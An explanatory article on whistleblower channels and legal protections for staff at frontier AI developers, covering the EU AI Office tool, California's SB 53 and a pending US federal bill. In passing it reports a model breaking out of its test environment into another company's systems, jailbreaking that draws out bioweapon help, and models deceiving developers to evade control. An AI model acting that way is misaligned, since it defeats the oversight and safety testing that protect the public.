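# Independent reporting channels and support organizations for AI insiders

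## What an outside reporting channel is and why AI staff might need one

Companies that train advanced AI models test them before release and keep many of the results private. The people who run those tests may learn of a danger or a breach of law that no regulator can see. An outside reporting channel, or outside channel, is a way for them to report it to someone beyond the company without making it public. The recipient may be a regulator, a lawyer or a nonprofit. The person reporting is an insider, meaning a current or former employee, contractor or adviser of an AI developer who holds non-public information through that work. Most of the debate concerns insiders at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

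Today's demand for such channels dates to June 2024, when thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They called for a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff could raise risks with the company's board, regulators and an independent organization with relevant expertise. In return, they accepted that staff should try such a process before going public, once an adequate one existed.

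Two years later, AI staff were still relying on informal ways to raise concerns. After Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned in September 2026, The Irish Times carried a New York Times report that AI researchers were comparing their fears in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and that some were urging top executives to pause development. Members of a group chat have no duty to act on concerns raised there.

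Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that employees are far better placed than a regulator to detect the risks. They cite evidence from other industries, where whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. These figures apply only loosely, at best, to AI. Fraud is already illegal, and people who find it can recognize it as fraud, but much of what worries AI staff is legal. Whistleblower law deals poorly with concerns about legal conduct.

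### What counts as outside

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the European Union's general law on whistleblowers, defines internal reporting as communication within an organization, external reporting as communication to the competent authorities, and public disclosure as putting information into the public domain. An outside channel is broader than external reporting in that sense because it also includes lawyers and nonprofits with no official powers.

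An internal hotline can look like an outside channel because the directive lets a company hire a third party to run it. An employee who calls may speak to someone at another firm and still be reporting internally. OpenAI has had a round-the-clock Integrity Line since April 2024, on which staff can raise concerns anonymously. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, reports that the company's spokesperson pointed to the line in reply to the open letter. Such a line may keep callers anonymous, but anonymity does little for an employee who is worried about the company's own judgement.

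Journalists are outside the company, but their job is to publish. *Should I Be An Anonymous Or Confidential Whistleblower?*, a guide from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a US law firm that represents whistleblowers, says that someone who goes to the news media cannot remain a confidential whistleblower. A reporter may keep the source's name secret, but the source still gives up most of the control over how much the public learns.

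A public statement has no particular recipient. The outpouring after Coxon's posts led members of Congress from both parties to call for investigations, but nobody was obliged to answer him. By contrast, an authority that receives a report under the directive must normally acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six where the case justifies it. The directive protects a public disclosure only under certain conditions, such as when an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action in time, or when the person reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent. Ganz and Koch write that legal protection for going public would be unprecedented in the United States.

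Publicity sometimes gets results that a channel does not. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clauses from its exit agreements after press coverage in May 2024. That July, insiders complained about the company's non-disclosure agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, but AIWI found no public record of whether the regulator took any direct action. The case for outside channels is therefore that some information should not be public, rather than that they work better than the press. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research group LawAI, warns that publishing details of a dangerous capability could make it easier for others to reproduce.

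### An invented case

Suppose an engineer works at a frontier AI developer with 4,000 staff. A test on a new model has produced a dangerous result, and the engineer sees that the summary for the people deciding on release omits it. Forty people could open the test report. Twelve opened it that week, and three had objected in writing.

The engineer has four questions. Is this serious? Is it lawful to tell anyone? Who can act on it? Will I be found?

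Seriousness is harder to judge than it looks, because the engineer sees only one document and one gap. Whoever wrote the summary may have had a decent reason for the omission, such as a later run that failed to reproduce the result or a fault the company had already fixed. The numbers also make the engineer easier to identify, because each one shrinks the anonymity set, the group of people who could be the source on the available evidence.

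### Four jobs

The engineer is unlikely to find one office that can deal with all of this. An outside channel may advise the engineer before any report exists, helping them judge whether the omission matters and what the law allows. It may represent the engineer in a letter to a regulator or in court. It may receive the report. It may also investigate, which here would mean finding out whether somebody kept the result from the people deciding, and why. The nearest legal term for investigating is the directive's "follow-up", which covers any step to assess whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, to deal with the breach.

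Few bodies do more than two of these jobs. Lawyers advise and represent; the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the group behind the 2024 letter without charge. The EU's AI Office receives reports and follows up on them through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI advises insiders and refers them to outside lawyers for legal help. Its Third Opinion service lets them put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. The Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada's *How Am I Protected?* describes an office that investigates and can also approve up to $3,000 for legal advice, which a lawyer gives without the commissioner taking part in the conversation.

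Investigators and representatives are separate for a good reason. An investigator has to be fair to the accused, who under the directive has the presumption of innocence and a right to be heard, while a representative has to take the client's side. If one office did both, an engineer could not safely tell it where their story is weak. The separation is not absolute, since the directive allows a single independent authority to supply advice and other support, and a handful of examples cannot show that the pattern holds everywhere. Still, confusing the roles can do an insider serious harm. An engineer who tells only an adviser has not yet reached anyone who can delay a release, and one who writes straight to a regulator may face an investigation without a lawyer.

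### Confidential, anonymous, privileged

A report is confidential when the recipient knows who wrote it and promises not to reveal the name. In Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?*, the condition is that nobody reveals the name without the reporter's consent. A report is anonymous when even the recipient does not know who wrote it. People often confuse the two, as Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* notes. Legal privilege is a separate rule that, with exceptions, protects communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice from compelled disclosure.

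An outside channel may not be able to keep a person's identity confidential throughout a case. Once the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada opens an investigation into a public servant's reprisal complaint, the office can no longer keep the person's identity confidential, and it becomes public information if the case goes before the tribunal. What the person told a lawyer stays privileged. The EU directive also allows an exception to confidentiality, though a narrower one as written. An authority may reveal a name only where the law makes this a necessary and proportionate obligation in an investigation or a court case, and it must tell the person beforehand unless the warning would jeopardise the proceedings.

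A person can be anonymous to some people and known to others. Six of the thirteen signatures on the 2024 letter read "Anonymous", four of them with OpenAI listed as the current employer. Readers could not identify these six people, but whoever gathered the signatures very likely could, so the six relied on that person's promise of confidentiality. An author who is anonymous to everyone needs no such promise, but the report is less useful because the recipient usually cannot ask follow-up questions unless the channel has an inbox for two-way messages. The European Union directive lets each member state decide whether its authorities must accept anonymous reports, but it protects anonymous authors against retaliation if they are later identified. The text of an unsigned report can also contain clues to its author. For example, an engineer who quotes a document that only twelve people opened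 greatly narrows down who the author could be.

Privilege protects a client's conversations with a lawyer, but not the documents they file in court. In the United States, a person who sues over fraud against the government under the False Claims Act files the complaint under seal, meaning in secret. The National Whistleblower Center, a US nonprofit, warns that the court may eventually unseal the complaint and expose the person's name, though the talks with the lawyer remain privileged. The engineer also cannot assume that privilege covers conversations with every sympathetic listener. A technical expert at a nonprofit can promise silence, but the promise does not by itself create privilege.

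### Dangers that break no law

Suppose the engineer now asks a US lawyer whether the company may punish someone for making a report. General whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. No general federal statute covers whistleblowers in the private sector, though there are federal laws for particular industries and subjects, and states have their own laws. LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers, most of which have their headquarters in California. The section forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company, but it does not apply if the company has violated nothing.

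LawAI gives an example similar to the engineer's. Internal tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway. An employee who reports this to the government has no protection under section 1102.5 unless the company's conduct broke some law or regulation. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a real event in which an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. They write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, on the Lawfare podcast *A Right to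 Warn*, said the problem arises because the technology has moved so fast that the legal system has not had a chance to decide whether such dangers should count as violations.

The engineer's own case is even less clear, because leaving a result out of an internal summary is not obviously unlawful. It might be part of something unlawful if the company later misdescribed the model to investors or a regulator, or if a law written for AI, such as California's SB 53, covered the omission. The engineer may have no way of knowing whether either condition holds.

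Trade-secret law has the same gap. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A test result can easily be a trade secret, and an engineer who suspects a danger but no violation cannot count on this immunity when disclosing one.

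Some laws are exceptions and protect reports of danger even when no law has been broken. US federal employees are protected when they disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", and railway workers, as LawAI notes in a separate commentary, are protected when they report a hazardous condition in good faith. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* lists New York as a state whose law covers serious and specific risks to public health or safety. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the only exception among the states, but this appears to be a mistake, since the Illinois statute that LawAI quotes also protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger. The EU directive also goes slightly beyond illegality by covering acts that defeat the purpose of the Union's rules, though a report must still relate to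 an existing rule.

LawAI objects to protecting all disclosures about frontier models because a company could then obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away one employee. This concern is serious, but much less so if the report goes to a recipient who can keep it secure. LawAI proposes that lawmakers protect good-faith reports of "substantial and specific" dangers and, if developers fear for their secrets, limit the protection to reports made to a designated government office or hotline. The concern that danger, unlike a breach of law, is a matter of opinion seems weaker, since federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades and, according to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover dangers that violate no law, which is the gap LawAI identifies.

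Even a fully protected engineer may find that nobody has the power to act on the warning. Ganz and Koch hold that an agency with the power to act on disclosures matters as much as the protections, and that the agency needs enough technical AI expertise to evaluate what it receives. Under the EU directive, an authority without the legal power to handle a report must pass it to one that has that power. Where no law covers the danger, there may be no such authority.

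## Government channels that already accept reports from AI staff

The European Union and California both have channels meant for AI staff, but they suit different kinds of reports. The EU's AI Office runs an online tool that lets insiders write to specialists anonymously, though EU law protects them only if the report concerns a breach of the rules. California protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no law, but state officials may lack the power to act on it.

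### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against providers of general-purpose models. The Commission opened the Office's whistleblowing channel on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls it the first channel in the world dedicated to AI professionals. AIWI gave the Office some input on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral judge of them.

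People can use the European Commission's tool if they have a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models or of an AI system that the Office supervises. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies as examples. They don't have to work in Europe. According to AIWI, an employee in California can file a report.

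Reports are mainly meant to cover suspected violations of the AI Act. At launch, the Commission also welcomed information on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted by AIWI. But the Office can penalise breaches of the Act, and the directive protects people who report breaches, so someone who reports a dangerous but lawful activity may be heard without any penalty following or any protection for themselves.

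Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language and attach documents. The Office can then post questions in a secure inbox, where they can answer without giving a name. A report sent from a company laptop may still leave a trace with the employer.

According to Pingen, the timetable largely follows the directive's, with feedback normally due within three months, but the Office has seven working days to confirm receipt rather than seven calendar days. It also commits to saying within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case.

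According to AIWI, three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI stresses that the AI Office voluntarily accepted the confidentiality standards in the European Union's directive. The directive defines a "competent authority" as a national one, and its detailed rules on running a reporting channel apply to those authorities. So as far as the directive goes, a whistleblower who writes to the AI Office is relying on the Office's own commitment. AIWI said at the launch that it could not verify the protections in practice.

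The Office can impose penalties if it finds a breach. *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land, puts the maximum fine for most infringements of the Act at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It also reports that amendments in effect since 27 July 2026 introduced inspection powers and periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It is not known whether a staff report has ever led to any of these measures. The European Commission's page on the tool, last updated on 31 July 2026, gives no figures for reports received, investigations opened or breaches found.

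### Did protection begin in August 2026?

Legal protection against retaliation very probably covers people who report through the European Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act, although the Commission does not say so on the tool's page. Article 87 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning, given when the tool opened, that this protection would cover such reports only from 2 August 2026.

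The Union amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed some of its duties, but PPC Land reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August as planned. Nothing in PPC Land's account of the amendments suggests a delay to Article 87. The Commission's page no longer carries the warning, though the Commission has not announced there that protection has begun.

A harder problem is that a directive works through national law. Before the start date, Koivula and Koch warned in a guide on a website maintained by the Future of Life Institute that some member states might be late in extending their whistleblower laws to the AI Act. (Koch founded AIWI, so the two sources are not independent.) All member states had enacted a whistleblower law by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission report had found shortcomings in several of them, both in the breaches they covered and in their protection against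 retaliation. When the guide appeared, Ireland had not yet designated a regulator to receive reports about AI.

An insider in a country that lags could use AIWI's argument that the AI Act is a product safety law and the European Union's directive has always covered product safety, but this argument is not secure. The directive covers breaches of the particular acts in its annex, not of product safety law in general, and the AI Act is not among the acts that had amended the directive by the end of 2024. A lawyer might do better to show that the same facts breach an older law on product safety or data protection.

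The protection also depends on the law governing the working relationship, a limit that no national parliament can fix by catching up. Koivula and Koch explain that citizenship is irrelevant and that someone outside the Union on an EU employment contract is covered. A French citizen who works in San Francisco on a Californian contract is not covered, though the tool will accept that person's report.

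Writing before the tool existed, Koivula and Koch also expected national authorities to offer stronger protection than a direct report to an EU body. The directive only partly supports this. Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU bodies under the same conditions as people who report to national authorities. The advantage of a national authority is that it has a legal duty to acknowledge and follow up the report.

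Some dangers breach no rule. Article 2(8) of the AI Act, in the copy held by the Emerging Technology Observatory, exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Some of the most worrying test results come from that period. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether risks that arise solely from a company's internal use of a model would qualify. The directive helps a little by covering reasonable suspicions about breaches that are "very likely to occur" and about attempts to conceal breaches. A report that a company is about to release a model without the required risk assessment could therefore qualify before the release.

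### The complaint tools that require a name

The Commission runs two other channels that an insider could easily mistake for the whistleblower tool. One is the AI Act Complaint Tool, which is open to any person or organization with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act. The Commission states that the tool is not anonymous and requires identification and contact details.

The tool is also unsuitable for most of what frontier staff could report, because it only accepts complaints about AI systems under the Office's exclusive competence. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, explains that these are mainly systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms or search engines. The tool excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties of model providers,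 including the duty to evaluate the most advanced models and reduce their systemic risks. An engineer who used it to report a suppressed safety test would have disclosed their name in a complaint that the Office has to reject.

The remaining channel does accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, but only from companies that build products on another provider's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* requires a signed form, sent by email. PPC Land reports that the company named in the complaint can get access to the file, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after it closes the case. PPC Land also notes that the general complaint tool has its own "Secure Inbox", so an insider can't tell from an inbox whether a channel is anonymous.

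### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

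Staff may find it hard to tell whether their employer meets these tests. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. The list has probably grown since, but it depends on what companies disclose about their training runs.

The law's central term is "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

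- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Information already publicly accessible in a substantially similar form does not count, nor does lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in the value of a company's shares is not property damage.

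Only a "covered employee" can rely on SB 53 to report such a risk. This is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Everyone else has to rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which requires a suspected violation of the law. SB 53 still helps them because it gives companies new legal duties, and employees can report suspected violations of those duties. For example, any employee can now report a false public statement about catastrophic risk.

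| Who reports | A catastrophic danger that breaks no law | A suspected breach of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protection for a report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The same, plus protection under section 1102.5 for a report to any government agency |
| Any other employee | No protection under either law | Protection under section 1102.5 |
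| Contractor | No protection, unless a court treats the person as an employee | The same |

Under SB 53, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the reported danger or breach is real. The developer may not use a contract to prevent the report. If the developer punishes the employee and the matter reaches court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

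Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to LawAI, the Attorney General refers calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. The person who answers may therefore have no part in deciding whether to investigate.

### How confidential a Californian report is

The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists and companies cannot use that act to obtain them. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may still send the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

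The employee's identity is missing from that list. This may be an oversight, because the provision on yearly summaries bars the Attorney General from including anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. LawAI goes further and says the outside channels have no anonymity or confidentiality requirements at all. The hotline has its own section of the Labor Code, 1102.7, and a caller would be wise to have a lawyer check what protections it provides before accepting LawAI's reading or relying on the hotline to keep their identity confidential.

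SB 53 separately requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Mostly, these are events that have already hurt someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

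Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office must review developers' reports, but it "may" review reports from the public, which include any that an insider submits through the portal. SB 53 does not list the Office among the recipients of a covered employee's warning about a danger, which LawAI finds odd. An employee who believes that the company missed the 15-day deadline can still report this to the Office under section 1102.5, because missing the deadline is a violation and the Office is a government agency.

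California has published no figures on staff reports under SB 53, and the law does not require any until 2027. Starting on 1 January of that year, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual anonymized, aggregated summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary will not include reports made only to a federal authority or reports from employees who are not covered. If the office receives only a few reports, it may also have to leave out most of the informative detail, because a detailed account of one report could identify its author.

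### What LawAI finds wrong with the law

LawAI thinks SB 53 greatly improves AI safety law in California but only partly succeeds in protecting whistleblowers. One complaint is that the law doesn't make clear who is covered. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because they have some responsibility for the risk that an outsider steals a model. A narrow reading would include only the safety team, or only the part of it that deals with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

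LawAI also objects to the threshold of 50 casualties. An employee can rarely calculate how many people a new kind of failure would hurt, and LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. The threshold seems a minor obstacle for the most extreme dangers, since someone with good reason to fear a biological weapon can easily have reason to fear more than 50 deaths. The limits on the type of incident look worse, because they exclude cyberattacks that a model helps a human carry out, however large the damage, and hundreds of deaths that occur separately instead of in one incident.

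The most serious criticism of SB 53 is that the government may be unable to act on a report. LawAI argues that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where no law has been broken, that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. SB 53 can therefore protect an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no law without giving anyone the power to remove it. Ganz and Koch identified the same problem in American law more generally.

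The penalties for retaliation are small as well. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower protections, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A lawsuit by the employee is probably the larger deterrent, because the employee can seek damages and the burden of proof favours them. Neither the state nor the bill's sponsors appear to have publicly answered LawAI's criticisms.

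### New York, Illinois and the SEC

New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but these may not include a reporting channel like California's, so each state's general whistleblower law is a safer starting point for staff there. Both whistleblower laws protect people who report certain dangers even when no law has been broken. LawAI notes that New York's also covers contractors, whom California leaves out.

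AI staff in any state can report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if they can frame their concern as a securities violation. The SEC accepts anonymous tips, but anyone who wants to stay anonymous and eligible for a financial award must use a lawyer. The lawyer verifies the client's identity, submits the tip and keeps the client's signed form. The client must still disclose their identity to the SEC before it pays an award.

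AI staff would usually argue that the company materially misled its shareholders about a danger. AIWI says that US insiders who write to the AI Office may also qualify for SEC protection on this basis, but that this requires a separate procedure and a lawyer. Reporting to the AI Office does not itself give them SEC protection or cause them to lose it.

The SEC has a much longer record than either of the AI channels. Koivula and Koch credit its whistleblower programme with more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. That total covers every kind of securities violation. It shows that the agency acts on tips in a field it has regulated for decades, but not how it would treat a tip about a dangerous model.

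### The engineer's report

Suppose the engineer from the earlier example works in California, and the test missing from the summary showed the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company plans to release the model in the United States and Europe in three weeks.

The engineer can use the AI Office's tool, since a job at a model provider is a professional connection. The report should be about the planned release and not just the test, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the engineer would write that the company is about to release a model without properly assessing or reducing one. If the company planned to use the model only internally, it would be much less clear that the engineer had anything to report.

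Timing is a problem. Fourteen working days is nearly three weeks, so the release might be only days away when the engineer learns that the Office is competent. Feedback could take another two months or more. The Office may move faster in an urgent case, but it does not promise this in its published timetable.

SB 53 applies more clearly to this case. Someone who tests for dangerous capabilities is very likely a covered employee, and expert help with a biological weapon is the first item in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The engineer would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, which could be difficult if a later run did not reproduce the result. But the engineer would not have to prove that leaving the result out of the summary was illegal.

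Withholding a risk assessment result from the people who decide whether to release a model may be illegal. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when making release decisions. If the framework promises that the decision-makers will see such results, withholding one could breach SB 53 before the release. Later publishing a summary of the assessments that omits the result could be a further breach, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The Attorney General could seek a penalty for either breach, but might not be able to seek one based on a warning about danger alone. The engineer should therefore compare the summary with the published framework before calling the hotline.

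SB 53 would not protect a contractor who ran the same tests. Nor would it protect an engineer who came across the report while working on an unrelated product, unless the engineer could point to a suspected breach. Either of them should be able to rely on the EU directive if they were on an Irish contract.

The engineer could send the same report to Brussels and Sacramento, but SB 53 protects a warning only when it goes to one of the listed recipients, which do not include foreign regulators. Its ban on restrictive contracts does not cover reports sent abroad either. With a Californian contract, the engineer would also have no EU protection against retaliation. They would depend on the AI Office keeping the report confidential and on the company failing to work out which of the twelve readers wrote it.

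## Proposals for a dedicated recipient of AI safety reports

California's SB 53 can protect an engineer who reports a danger to the Attorney General even if the danger breaks no law, but the Attorney General may then be unable to act on the report. A dedicated recipient would be an office whose job is to receive such reports, with staff who understand them and, ideally, the power to act. It could be a unit at a government AI safety institute, an existing regulator with new powers, a new independent body created by statute, or a legally recognized private body.

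### Four designs

Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government institutes that test frontier models. A reporting desk at either would give the engineer's report to people who run the same kinds of tests and could probably tell quite quickly whether the missing result mattered. But neither institute can order a developer to hand over documents. Both depend on developers' cooperation, and a developer might stop cooperating if it thought an institute was using the company's staff as informants. The scrutiny of unreleased models that President Trump ordered in June 2026 is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

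LawAI thinks any federal whistleblower bill should set up a government office or hotline. It cites federal laws on railways and road transport that direct an agency to write rules on how workers can report security problems. It saw the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, as the natural choice, but only if the Trump administration kept President Biden's reporting requirements for frontier developers. That was already doubtful, because Trump had revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025. Any existing regulator would also need new powers over dangers that break no rule, which California's Attorney General lacks.

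An independent statutory body would have its own budget and a head whom ministers could not easily dismiss. It would also have to compete with developers for the same few experts and build secure systems from scratch. US aviation gets some of this independence more cheaply. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential safety reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them with the aviation regulator. This works well for learning about hazards in general, but it would not help the engineer much, because nobody can stop a release using a report that doesn't name the company.

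California's SB 813 proposes a private version, in which "semiprivate standards organizations" would regulate AI. According to LawAI, an organization applying to become one would have to explain how it planned to implement and enforce whistleblower protections. Such a body could pay salaries that a government office cannot. However, if developers can choose which body oversees them, each body has a reason to avoid being stricter than the others.

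The table compares the designs. Where no such body exists yet, the entries are judgements about how one would probably work.

| Design | Technical skill | Power to compel documents | Independence | Handling of secrets | Duty to answer the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk at a safety institute | High | None at present | Relies on developers for access and on government for money | Already works with unreleased models | None at present |
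| Existing regulator with new powers | Often low at first | Yes, within its remit | Better against industry than against politicians | Has procedures for company secrets | Depends on the statute |
| Independent statutory body | Has to recruit | Yes, if the statute grants it | Strongest | Has to build systems | Easy to include in the statute |
| Recognized private body | Potentially high | Only through contracts or conditions of recognition | Weak if developers choose or pay it | Depends on its contracts | Depends on the terms of recognition |

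In choosing a recipient, the power to compel documents should probably count for more than technical skill. Ganz and Koch ask only that an agency "have, or have ready access to" AI expertise, so a regulator could borrow staff from a safety institute. An institute would find it much harder to acquire a regulator's legal powers. The best design a government could set up soon therefore seems to be a regulator that receives the reports and calls on an institute for technical help.

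It is vulnerable to political pressure. The White House wants its new interagency Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States ahead of the rest of the world in AI. A regulator whose head can be fired at will by the president may be slow to act on a report that would delay an American model. This risk is the best argument for a separate statutory body, despite the cost.

Ganz and Koch's guide for AIWI lists what any agency receiving reports from AI staff should have, but does not propose a new body. The agency should have expertise, systems that keep the information and the whistleblower's identity confidential, and a way to report anonymously. It should acknowledge reports and give substantive feedback by fixed deadlines, as the EU directive requires. Independent fact-finders should oversee investigations, and the agency should regularly publish anonymized figures on cases, outcomes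 and processing times. Ganz and Koch consider the deadlines essential because they see the expectation that nothing will be done as the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. The guide is advocacy, since AIWI campaigns for such laws, but most of its demands match what EU law already requires of national authorities.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the main federal proposal, would make it illegal to retaliate against people who report to existing recipients, but it would not create a new one. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

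The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, even if they don't work for an AI developer, because it defines an employer as practically anyone in business who pays for their work. It appears not to cover unpaid advisers.

Reports of two kinds of problem would qualify. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would need only a reasonable belief and would not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

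The wording still leaves gaps. A danger qualifies only if the employer also failed to respond to it properly. The engineer could cite the missing test result as a sign of such a failure, and would still be protected if the company turned out to have fixed the fault, as long as the engineer's belief was reasonable. A breach of state law does not qualify on its own, so an employee who reported a violation of SB 53 would have to show that it also involved a danger of this kind. Ganz and Koch recommend covering both state and federal law.

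The bill protects reports to:

- the Attorney General or the appropriate regulatory official;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- a supervisor, or a colleague whom the person reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem.

The second item does not specify a federal agency, so a state agency plausibly counts. It is unclear whether the EU's AI Office would count. Journalists and nonprofits are not on the list.

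The bill would protect the engineer from being fired for writing to a senator, but it would not require the senator or any other recipient to investigate, reply, or keep the engineer's name confidential. It also would not set up a hotline or office to receive reports.

The bill would create a remedy for retaliation. An affected person could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if there were no final decision within 180 days, sue the employer in federal court and request a jury trial. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or require arbitration first. The Labor Department would handle the retaliation rather than the safety concern, and it would have to notify the employer of the complaint, so the process is unsuitable for anonymous warnings. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs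 Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill offers no financial reward.

### Why the bill has not passed

The bill has had plenty of support. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsored the House version, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate's health and labor committee, which has jurisdiction over the bill, to support it.

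In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

Grassley then tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a Senate procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 still listed the bill as pending on 5 November. The failure is little indication of how many senators oppose the bill. On 16 September, Rand Paul had blocked another AI bill with a single objection, as reported in Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That bill would have required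 developers to install an emergency off switch, and Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first.

The Act will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A member would then have to reintroduce it, and it would go back to committee. Adding it to the defence bill is the most likely way to avoid this, and members were still pushing in November to add other technology measures to that bill.

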